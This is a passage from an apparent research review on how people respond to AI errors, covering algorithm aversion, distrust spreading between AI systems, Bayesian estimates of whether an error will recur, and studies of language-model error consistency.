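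They could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, winning 50 cents for each one it drew correctly. After each bid, the computer picked a random price. Participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, and the others did neither. Because the bid determined only whether they bought the chance, not how much they paid, they had no reason to bid more or less than they thought it was worth. Someone who thought the tool had a 50% chance of success, and cared only about the average payoff, would bid 25 cents. Bidding more would risk paying, say, 35 cents for a chance worth 25, and bidding less would risk missing the chance to buy it for 15.

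More errors by the tool lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The average bid was also slightly lower after errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) than after errors on hard ones (25 cents), but that difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce bids more.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A difference of 5 percentage points in the expected chance of success, as in the ChatGPT experiment, is worth only 2.5 cents when the prize is 50 cents. Anthis and colleagues planned their sample to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so they could easily have missed an effect half that size. Bids also varied only slightly with the error rate itself. Participants who had seen the tool succeed 90% of the time bid as if its chance of success were about 54%, and those who had seen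 it succeed half the time bid as if it were about 42%. Some may have disliked the risk of losing money, or doubted that they could write good instructions.

Willingness to pay also depends on whether people can work around the errors. Someone who notices that the tool fails on simple diagrams can bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the average bid may hardly change. Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that people may accept an unusual pattern of errors if the pattern is clear, as it was in this experiment because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty. The supervisor might likewise think worse of an assistant that cannot copy a number, but still pay for it to write summaries.

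Some results suggested that easy errors did affect beliefs. Participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them fell more after easy errors than after hard ones, though the difference was significant only in a one-sided test. People who rarely read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. This second result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

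### From one AI system to another

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) provides the main evidence on generalization between systems. It reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total, mostly about government benefits. In one, 205 people read a short article, based on a real case in Arkansas, about a woman with cerebral palsy who had received 56 hours of home care a week. The state then used an algorithm to recalculate her hours, and it cut them to 32 without explanation. Half the participants read this version, and the other half read that a person had made the decision. They then rated how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, employed by Kentucky would make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

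Participants who had read about the algorithm gave an average rating of 5.32, compared with 4.84 for those who had read about the person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations (d = 0.36). The researchers found similar effects in other groups and other kinds of decision.

| Decision | Participants | Another algorithm will err | Another person will err | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | Online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
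| Social Security payments | Nationally representative US sample | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Unemployment fraud checks | People with a technology background | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | Online workers who read the usual error rate | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

These differences are about as large as the one Belanche and colleagues found after a failed hotel check-in, but here people were judging a system that had not made the original mistake. Everyone in these comparisons had read about a failure, so it is hard to know how much of the difference came from the article and how much from an existing belief that algorithms are bad at such work. In the last experiment in the table, participants were told that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are inaccurate, which reduces this problem. But that figure covered all calculations, so participants could still have thought that algorithms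 did worse than people.

Longoni and colleagues think people generalize more from an algorithm's mistake than from a person's because they see algorithms as more alike than people. In the unemployment benefits experiment, 502 participants rated how alike algorithms, or people, doing this kind of work were. The average rating was 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people, a large difference (d = 0.96). These ratings statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point difference in expected errors. Participants' scores on a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms made no significant difference to how much they generalized.

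Participants also attributed the algorithm's decision to internal causes more than they did the person's, but this did not explain why they generalized more. The researchers measured only locus, so the result is weak evidence for or against Weiner's theory, which predicts that expectations depend more on stability than on locus. Some of their questions also fit software poorly, such as whether the algorithm had acted from intrinsic motivation.

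A further experiment, with 403 participants, tested the explanation by changing how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read that different states use different contractors to train their algorithms, which therefore have little in common. Reading this lowered the expected chance of error for another algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, about half a standard deviation. Ratings for another person hardly changed (from 4.39 to 4.45). The difference between algorithm and person shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19 and was no longer significant. As predicted, the message affected ratings of algorithms and people differently, but that interaction was small (partial eta squared of 0.02, or about 2% of the variation left after setting aside the other effects).

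This is the best evidence for the similarity explanation, because the researchers manipulated the belief as well as measuring it. It also makes it less likely that a general dislike of algorithms is the whole explanation, since that dislike should have persisted despite the message about contractors. But the message said it would be hard to put the algorithms in one homogeneous group, which came close to telling participants not to generalize.

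Human oversight also removed the difference between algorithms and people. In one experiment, 304 participants read about an error in Michigan's disability benefits and judged a different system in Ohio. The average rating was 5.39 for an algorithm working alone and 4.60 for a person (d = 0.59). For an algorithm that helped a person make the final decision, it was 4.30, which was lower than for the algorithm alone (d = 0.81) and not significantly different from the rating for the person. Longoni and colleagues argue that when a person is involved, people no longer see the system as a member of a separate group of algorithms. But participants may have expected the person in Ohio to catch the algorithm's mistakes, even if they believed that the two states' algorithms had the same faults.

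Generalizing in this way might affect what people do. In one study, 201 parents and expectant parents read about errors in a family benefits program. Those who read about an algorithm's errors said they were less likely to apply for the benefit in their own state if it also used an algorithm (d = 0.55). The effect was smaller in a representative sample asked about disability benefits (d = 0.27). Participants in both samples said what they would do in an imagined situation, and someone who needed the money might apply anyway.

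### Similar, or just unable to learn?

Distrust might also spread partly because people believe AI is inflexible and cannot learn. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose this explanation in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, which consistently found that people generalized more broadly from AI errors than from comparable human errors.

The belief that an AI system cannot learn explains why people would expect the same system to fail again, but not why they would expect a different one to fail. A supervisor who thinks the assistant cannot learn could still buy a competitor's product that never had the fault. Distrust spreads only if the supervisor also thinks that the other product probably has similar faults, or that AI in general is too rigid for the work. The two explanations, that AI cannot learn and that AI systems are alike, may therefore depend on each other. An experiment could separate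 them by varying whether the second system comes from the same developer and whether it learns from corrections.

If people distrust a second chatbot because they think all chatbots are alike, information about how the two differ should help. If they think no chatbot can learn, evidence that developers have fixed earlier errors might help more. Longoni and colleagues asked about "an algorithm" with no name or developer, which may have encouraged people to judge algorithms as a group. Someone who has used several chatbots may have noticed differences between them, and so generalize less. But generalizing could be reasonable if different models make the same errors.

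## When is it right to treat an AI error as a fixed fault?

People expect an AI's mistake to be somewhat more likely to recur than a person's. The hotel and restaurant experiments can't show whether this is a bias, because the service was imaginary and its errors had no true rate of recurrence. To find out, researchers would need to estimate how likely an error is to recur after it happens once.

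### How much one error reveals

Suppose the assistant always fails on a certain share of the kinds of input it receives, π, and makes random slips at a rate p on the rest. After one error, Bayes' rule gives the probability q that the error came from a fixed fault:

q = π / (π + (1 − π)p)

The top of the fraction is the share of inputs that fail because of a fixed fault, and the bottom is the share that fail for either reason. If the supervisor submits the same input again, a fixed fault will certainly produce another error, while an ordinary input will produce one at the usual rate p. The forecast of recurrence is therefore:

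q + (1 − q)p

Suppose the assistant processes 10,000 different invoices, π is 1% and p is 5%. It fails on 100 invoices because of fixed faults and on about 495 of the other 9,900 by chance. Fixed faults therefore cause only 17% of the 595 errors. Some of the chance errors will also recur, which raises the forecast to 21%.

| Inputs with a fixed fault (π) | Slip rate on the rest (p) | Chance of a repeat after one error | Chance of a repeat after two errors on the same input |
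|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 54% | 96% |
| 1% | 5% | 21% | 81% |
| 1% | 1% | 51% | 99% |

The last two rows differ only in how often the system slips at random. An error by a system that rarely slips is stronger evidence of a fixed fault, because chance is a less likely explanation. If p is zero, a single error proves a fixed fault. So someone who believes that machines never slip at random, as the perfect automation schema suggests, reasons soundly when they conclude from one error that the machine will fail again on that input. If they are wrong about a language model, it is because their belief about random slips is mistaken.

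The same formula applies to people. If the supervisor thinks π is 1% for the colleague and 5% for the assistant, and that both slip 5% of the time, the correct forecasts are 21% and 54%. If the supervisor's figures were accurate, this difference would not reflect bias.

The supervisor can also replace much of this guesswork with a test. A fault of this strict kind always produces a wrong answer, so one correct rerun on the same input rules it out, and the forecast returns to p. The rerun should start in a new conversation, because a second error in the same conversation may be partly a copy of the first. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small language models tend to repeat a failed action that is still in their context.

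Real faults may not cause an error every time. Suppose faulty inputs fail 80% of the time, and π and p are both 5%. One error puts the probability of a fault at 46%, and a correct rerun lowers it to 15%. The chance of an error on the next attempt is then about 16%, roughly three times the ordinary rate. One correct rerun is therefore reassuring, but several make sense for an important invoice.

### How current models err

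A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that its developer sets during training. The weights of a deployed model normally stay the same between updates, so a weakness remains during that time however many users complain about it. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a model gave the same answers to 18 test cases after the researchers unloaded and reloaded it, although the answers did not exactly match responses stored earlier.

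Random sampling can keep an error from repeating, because a model draws each word or part of a word from a probability distribution. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that even a temperature of zero guarantees identical output only if the rest of the system is deterministic, which in practice depends on the hardware, the numerical software and how the system groups requests together.

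How far these two influences offset each other varies widely between tasks. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model labeled 93 items from contracts under 12 repeated conditions. It gave the same label all 12 times on 76 items, and six of those labels were wrong. This suggests that π is about 6% on this task, close to the 5% in the first row of the table.

Persistent errors were much more common in a test of harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed results from 53 students in a graduate computer science class, who ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times on each question they were assigned. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. On 28% of these, the full GPT-4.1 model kept choosing a wrong answer for every student who tested it, meaning that at least 80% of its answers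 agreed and at most 30% were correct. If π were as high as 28% and p were 5%, a single error would have an 89% chance of being a fixed fault.

That estimate is probably too high for everyday work. GPT-4.1 is an old model, most questions had only a few testers, and some of the repetition came from the order of the options rather than their content. Step-by-step reasoning also reduced the share of questions that a smaller model in the same family persistently got wrong, from 11% to 8%.

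Longer reasoning may also make the remaining errors more random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family. They divided each model's error into a consistent part, as when a model picks the same wrong option every time, and a variable part, as when its wrong answers are scattered. The variable part made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. That share was also larger among the longer answers to any given question, so question difficulty alone does not explain the difference. The researchers note that trying again often fixes these variable errors.

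Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models were often less consistent in their errors on hard tasks, though this trend was noisy. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They argue that answers can vary because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference, and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend in the same data. In their test of 175 clear questions, leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic held a single position across all 20 samples on 71% to 94% of questions. But a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as perfectly consistent on this measure, so the result doesn't show how many errors are fixed. Ambiguity is also a poor explanation when a model's answers to an arithmetic problem vary.

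*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability of 18 models on tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Its 544 questions were grouped into 136 families of four closely related items. A model passes a family only by solving all four items across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants.

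Random slips alone could cause a drop like this. A model that is right 97% of the time and errs by chance has an 89% chance of getting four answers in a row right and a 61% chance of getting 16 in a row. The same five models scored 100% when success within four tries was enough, which suggests that few of their failures were strict fixed faults. So a user who caught one of these models miscounting mugs would have good reason to ask again before giving up on it.

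The same question may also reach the model with different text around it. Many chatbots keep notes from past conversations, so two users can submit the same invoice and give the model different inputs. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding an irrelevant passage to graduate economics problems lowered the average accuracy of 38 models from 62% to 49%. In the contract study, changing the mix of requests reduced the Sonnet model's consistency by 20 percentage points, though the sample was small and the true effect could be anywhere from about 7 to 37 points. An error can therefore recur reliably in one setting and disappear in another without any change to the model.

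### How often people repeat their own errors

People repeat their errors too, and not only because some questions are hard for everyone. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked people about simple everyday situations. In one, the soup is on the table, somebody turns on the stove, and participants choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Many wrongly choose "warmer". Later in the session, 70 participants retried questions they had answered incorrectly. Getting a question wrong the first time raised the odds of getting it wrong again by a factor of 3.84, after allowing for differences between participants and between questions. Some participants justified their wrong answers.

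Human judgment also has a good deal of randomness. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews research in which teachers gave different marks to the same work when they graded it again. In one study, 28 graders of computing assignments were inconsistent in this way even though they shared a rubric. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared people with nine models on questions about values and found that people gave the same answer to reworded versions about 85% of the time. One model did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight always did. Questions about values have no right answer, so this is only indirect evidence about errors, but it is consistent with the idea that people vary more than models.

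Only an experiment that gave people and models the same tasks, and retested both in the same way, could show whose errors are more persistent. Correction would probably widen any difference, because a colleague can remember the correction next quarter, while the assistant will start its next conversation with the same weights. So it may well be reasonable to expect an AI's mistake to recur more than a person's, at least for the same input and until the next update. The existing evidence can't show whether people overestimate or underestimate the difference.

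### From one input to similar ones

To use the forecast, the supervisor has to decide what counts as the same kind of input. The fault might affect one invoice, every invoice with a smudged column, or all sums.

Some faults are very narrow. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) made about 100,000 versions of each of several school math problems by changing the names and numbers. They ran three small models on the problems many times and counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong. In some problems, a single value accounted for most of the failures. On a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of one Qwen model's failures occurred when the ratio specified 1 cup of water. In one version, the ratio was 15 teaspoons of sugar to 1 cup of water and the total number of teaspoons and cups was 736, so the answer was 690 teaspoons of sugar. The model needlessly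 converted a cup into 16 teaspoons and answered 360. The other two models had similar weak points, one involving the fraction 2/7 and the other the number 35.

This is some of the clearest evidence that language models have something like fixed faults. The failures became more concentrated when the researchers took the majority vote over more answers, which filters out random slips. But a value involved in most failures may still be harmless most of the time. If a model fails on 0.1% of problems, and a value found in one in 20 problems accounts for 86% of the failures, the model still fails on less than 2% of the problems with that value. The researchers also left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to analyze, so faults may be less concentrated elsewhere.

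Errors also carry over to new versions of a task. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that loan officers ask about bank statements, using more than one set of invented documents for each question. When Gemini 3.1 Pro got one version wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get a second version wrong as when it got the first one right. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a small Mistral model.

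Toles and colleagues conclude that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs in the models rather than random variation. The ratio alone doesn't establish this. In the first row of the table, an error is also 10.7 times as likely after another error as after a correct answer (53.7% compared with 5%), but only about half of the errors come from fixed faults. Gemini got about 23% of the loan questions wrong. Given that error rate and Gemini's ratio, the same simple model implies that roughly three-quarters of Gemini's errors came from fixed faults. That estimate could be too high, because questions that are merely harder than others also produce repeated errors. Still, someone who sees Gemini misread one bank statement has good reason to check its answer to the same question about the next one.

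### Other tasks and other developers' models

The case for distrusting the assistant on unrelated tasks is weaker. A fault in how a model reads digits may affect other sums but has no obvious connection to its prose. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. According to Rojas, the most common problems were misjudging position, direction or paths in an image and miscounting objects. If a model miscounts the objects in a picture, that is a reason to check its other answers about pictures, but it is weaker evidence about how the model handles text. The true scores in the trivia experiment by Kelly, Kumar and colleagues also didn't justify generalizing more broadly across topics for an AI than for a person.

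People also see algorithms as more similar to one another than people are, and this is partly true of language models. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name an example of a category, such as a fruit, and compared their answers with people's first responses. On average, the most popular answer made up 69% of the models' responses but 36% of people's. For trees, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31% of people's. However, these questions don't test accuracy, and models that name the same tree may still make different mistakes.

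The main evidence on shared mistakes comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. Its widely quoted figure of 60% agreement is how often the two models chose the same wrong option.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
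|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Leading models may therefore share more errors than weaker ones, although an incorrect answer key would also make accurate models agree on a "wrong" answer. Random choice is also a rather low standard of comparison, since many models can choose the same plausible wrong option, just as many people can.

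More importantly, the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that one model errs when another does. A supervisor considering a switch to a competitor's assistant needs to know how often the new one fails on inputs the current one gets wrong, and that rate could be much less than 60%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that models can often make the same errors yet differ in which questions they get right. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. One assistant's error is therefore some reason to test a competitor on the same input, but not a good reason to assume the competitor will fail too. Agreement between the two is also weaker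 confirmation than it seems, because both may have chosen the same plausible wrong answer.

### Later versions

An error by one version of a model is not sound evidence of a fixed fault in the next. The argument that an error will recur depends on the weights staying the same, and a new version has different weights. The developer may have removed the old fault, or it may survive, for example because both versions learned from similar data. An update can also introduce new faults.

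*Humanity's First Exam* gives some idea of how quickly errors can disappear. It contains only questions that at least one of five models available in spring 2026 got wrong at least once in four attempts. By November, the best models got 96% to 98% of the exam right on a single try. A question that some model got wrong in spring was therefore a poor guide to what the best models would get wrong in autumn. This doesn't show that each developer fixed its own model's errors, because a single error by the weakest of the five was enough to include a question.

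Users may not notice when a developer replaces the model behind a product, since the product can keep its name. A supervisor who stopped giving the assistant invoices in spring should therefore retest the invoice with the swapped digits more than once after each update.

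## Do people rely on AI less than on other people, and what does an error change?

In experiments with numerical estimates, people who have not seen an algorithm make a mistake usually rely on it at least as much as on another person. After seeing its mistakes, many switch to a person, even one who is less accurate. Some of this change is a sensible response to an algorithm doing worse than expected, but people also reject algorithms they still believe are better.

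### Betting on a model or on oneself

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five studies in which people could earn money from either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. In the first, 361 people in a university lab played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real MBA students had done compared with their classmates. Success was a percentile that combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress two years after graduation. The model used the same eight facts about each applicant that participants saw, such as test scores and work experience.

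The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another saw the model's forecasts and the right answers for 15 applicants. A third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten new applicants, and the choice applied to all ten. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the right answer.

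The shares in the table come from *An example data analysis*, which reanalyzes the study's published data. Confidence ratings range from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

| Forecasts seen in practice | Chose the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own | 63% | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's | 26% | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 23% | 2.63 | 2.66 |

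Nearly two-thirds of the participants who had not seen the model's forecasts bet on the model, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Seeing their own errors made almost no difference to participants' choices. Yet they would have earned more on average by betting on the model ($1.78) than on their own forecasts ($1.38).

In the fourth study, another 354 people chose between the model and an earlier participant's forecasts. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were again less likely to choose it, so attachment to one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation. It may be part of it, because people seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own.

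In two online studies, participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers. The model's average error was about four ranks, compared with eight for participants. After ten practice forecasts, participants chose a forecaster for a single paid forecast, which earned them $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

The effect was much weaker in the airline studies. The published test statistics imply that the correlation between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model (0 means no relationship, 1 a perfect one) was 0.38 in the first study and 0.23 in the one with a stranger's forecasts, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in those two. In the smaller airline study, the effect was not statistically significant among participants who had seen the model do better than they did. The fall from two-thirds to a quarter is therefore a poor guide to how people react when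 an algorithm is clearly superior.

The payment rule mattered too. In the remaining study, 206 people saw both forecasters, and fewer bet on the model if a forecast within 20 percentiles earned the dollar. Dietvorst and colleagues found that this easier target made people more confident in themselves but did not change their confidence in the model.

In these studies, the model and the human forecaster made different errors, and the human's were usually larger. This makes the participants' tolerance of human error more striking. The studies are often cited as showing that people punish an algorithm more than a person for the same mistake, but a direct test of that claim needs to hold the error constant.

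### The same bad advice from a person or a computer

In *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017), participants made 14 forecasts about managing surgical operations, such as the average length of an operation, with advice from either a person or a computer. According to *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021), the advice was close to the truth until the sixth forecast, when everyone received advice that was far off. After that, participants advised by a computer reduced their use of the advice more than those advised by a person.

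Participants in this experiment did not generally prefer human advice, so the result seems to depend on the error. The experiment is closer than the MBA study to the supervisor's situation, in which a colleague and an assistant swap the same two digits. It is harder to say whether participants overreacted, because losing more trust in the computer would be reasonable if they believed that computers rarely make random mistakes. Participants had no relationship with either adviser, but they said they had much more in common with the human, which may have made them more forgiving of the human's error.

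*Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018) adds two studies to this one. Across the three, people judged automated advisers more harshly than human ones after bad advice, and the difference was greater when the automated adviser had replaced a person. This could matter at work, where an AI system often takes over a colleague's task. Employees might judge its first mistake partly against their memory of that colleague.

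### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, studied people who had received no information about their adviser's past performance. Participants made an estimate, received advice, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

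Suppose the supervisor first guesses that travel cost $4,000 last quarter. The assistant estimates $5,000, and the supervisor settles on $4,300. The supervisor has moved $300 of the possible $1,000, so the weight on advice is 0.30. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. When the adviser is another person with similar knowledge, averaging the two estimates (a weight of 0.50) is usually best, because the two people's errors partly cancel out. People typically move only 30% to 35% of the way toward the advice.

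In three of the experiments below, all participants received the same numerical advice, averaged from many people's estimates. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from other people and others that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. In the student experiment, the researchers reused the first task but described the human adviser as a single participant.

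| Task | Participants | Weight on human advice | Weight on algorithmic advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photo | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guessing weight, with students | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

People gave the algorithm more weight in every task, even when predicting whether one stranger would find another attractive or funny. The researchers asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgment and decision making, to predict the results of the romance experiment. On average, the academics expected people to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than advice from an algorithm, but people gave it about 12 points less.

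Participants may have taken the label as a sign of quality. Someone who reads that "an algorithm" produced a forecast may reasonably assume that it used more data than a group of strangers had. Algorithm appreciation is therefore not necessarily a bias, and neither is algorithm aversion.

Logg and colleagues also used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues, but without the practice forecasts. Participants bet on the algorithm 88% of the time when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and 66% of the time when it was their own. They were more confident in their own estimate than in a fellow participant's, which helps explain the difference. Studies that ask people to choose between an algorithm and themselves may therefore measure overconfidence as well as distrust of algorithms.

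People can favor an algorithm's advice over a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's advice averaged the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. According to Logg and colleagues, the ideal weight was 0.50 for the person. For the algorithm it was 1, because a participant's own guess adds almost nothing to an average of 314. Participants therefore underused the algorithm by more than they underused the person.

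Experts took less advice from both algorithms and people. The researchers recruited 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often than the general public did, and gave them the weight task and three forecasts about business and world politics. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, whereas the professionals heavily discounted both. With algorithmic advice, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The two groups differed in many other ways (67 of the 70 professionals were men, for example), and there were only three forecasts. But someone who supervises an AI system is often an expert in the task, so they may be less receptive to its advice than the volunteers in most experiments.

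### Do high expectations explain both results?

The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. In the MBA study, most people in the control group chose the model. Like that group, the participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not seen the algorithm perform. A simple explanation for both sets of findings is that people start with high expectations of algorithms and lower them after seeing errors, which is roughly what the perfect automation schema predicts.

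For a more detailed test, the table compares the expectations that the control group reported in 2015 with those of people who had seen both forecasters. The actual figures come from the paid forecasts. The 18% and 14% were calculated from the average bonuses, since each forecast within five percentiles earned $1.

| What participants estimated | Forecaster | Had seen neither | Had seen both | Actual |
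|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA forecasts within five percentiles | Model | 47% | 37% | 18% |
| | Participant | 37% | 32% | 14% |
| States ranked exactly right, out of 50 | Model | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| | Participant | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Average error for a state, in ranks | Model | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| | Participant | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

People started with high expectations. Someone who thought the model would come within five percentiles 47% of the time would expect about seven successes in 15 practice forecasts, but would probably have seen only two or three. Losing some confidence after that is reasonable. Even afterward, people thought both forecasters were about twice as accurate as they actually were.

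But people also expected far too much of the human forecaster. In the larger airline study, those who had seen both forecasters expected about half as many perfect rankings from each as the control group did. Their confidence in the model was clearly lower than the control group's (3.36 compared with 3.75), but their confidence in their own forecasts was almost the same (2.90 compared with 2.92). If inflated expectations were all that mattered, their confidence in themselves should have been lower too.

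The estimates of average error are better evidence of an overreaction. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to miss by 5.1 ranks, which was close to the truth. Those who had seen both forecasters expected it to miss by 6.5 ranks, so seeing the forecasts made their estimates of the model's error less accurate. Their estimates of their own error stayed almost exactly right.

In every row of the table, people who had seen both forecasters still thought on average that the model was better. In the first study, 77% of them bet on themselves anyway. The average could favor the model even if most people did not, and participants gave these estimates after making their choice, so some may have adjusted them to justify it. But among people in the larger airline study who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% chose it if they had not seen its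 forecasts and 55% if they had.

Lower expectations therefore explain only part of the change. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially after seeing the model perform. If people choose the human when their confidence is equal, a small loss of confidence in the model can change many decisions. In the first study, seeing the model's forecasts lowered participants' confidence in it by roughly half a point on a 5-point scale, just enough to bring it level with their confidence in themselves.

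Renier and colleagues used another method to test whether high expectations make errors less forgivable. Participants read about a man whom an algorithm or a person had wrongly rejected for a job or a mortgage. Some read that algorithms are better than people at such decisions, and others that the two are equally good. Which description they read made no clear difference to how harshly they reacted. However, the experiment measured feelings and intentions toward an imagined decision-maker, and one sentence about performance may not change a lifelong assumption about machines.

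### What the meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, usually by converting them to a common scale. Two recent ones use Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If people rate a human adviser 5 on average and an AI adviser 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is −0.50. Negative values mean people prefer the human. If ratings are normally distributed, a d of −0.50 means a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

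*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders judged how capable AI would seem in each situation and how much the situation seemed to require personal treatment. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than humans and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise, they preferred humans (d = −0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37). Predicting a product's sales is one task for which people tend to prefer AI, according to MIT Sloan.

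The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* splits the situations at the median of each rating and repeats the analysis. The last column gives the range in which 80% of similar new results should fall.

| Perceived AI capability | Need for personal treatment | Average d | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| Higher | Higher | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Lower | Higher | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
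| Lower | Lower | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

All four ranges include zero, so even in the situations most favorable to AI, a new study could easily find that people prefer humans. The need for personal treatment seems to count against AI only when AI looks capable. When it looked less capable, people preferred humans at least as strongly for impersonal tasks as for personal ones.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 effect sizes, from 76,142 participants, on consumers' responses to AI over two decades. The average d is −0.21. By the same calculation, a random rating of the human would be higher than one of the AI about 56% of the time. The preference for humans has weakened over the years, particularly in judgments of performance or competence, and was close to zero in the most recent studies. It was also weaker in studies with more realistic methods. This suggests that hypothetical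 scenarios, which much of the evidence on reactions to AI errors comes from, may exaggerate people's resistance to AI.

The trend over time is harder to interpret. People may have become more comfortable with AI or noticed that it works better, or researchers may have started to study different products. The two reviews also conflict on robots. *Not all AI is created equal* found the most negative responses to robots and other AI with a physical form, while *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that appreciation was stronger for robots than for algorithms without a body.

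Neither average measures the effect of an error. The first review includes the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, Prahl and Van Swol, and Logg and colleagues, but it did not test whether results differed when participants had seen the AI make a mistake. An average that combines people's reactions before and after an error could be close to zero even if the error had a large effect. The review also provides little evidence about today's language models, because it includes no articles from after 2022.

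### Explanations that need no attribution bias

People may turn away from an algorithm after an error because they have good reason to doubt that it is better than they are, even if they judge the cause of the error correctly. In the first MBA study, 90 people saw both their own results and the model's, and the model had the smaller average error for only 61 of them. The other 29 had seen no evidence that the model was better, so betting on themselves was a defensible choice. But only 21 of the 90 chose the model, so at least 40 people must have seen it do better and still bet on themselves.

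They may also have wanted to keep control of the decision. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) lists agency first among the possible causes of the aversion, along with moral or emotional qualms and a belief in people's unique skills. A wish for control fits the finding that people were more willing to give up a stranger's forecasts than their own. It can't explain why seeing the model's errors also made people more likely to choose the stranger's forecasts, since they controlled neither the model nor the stranger.

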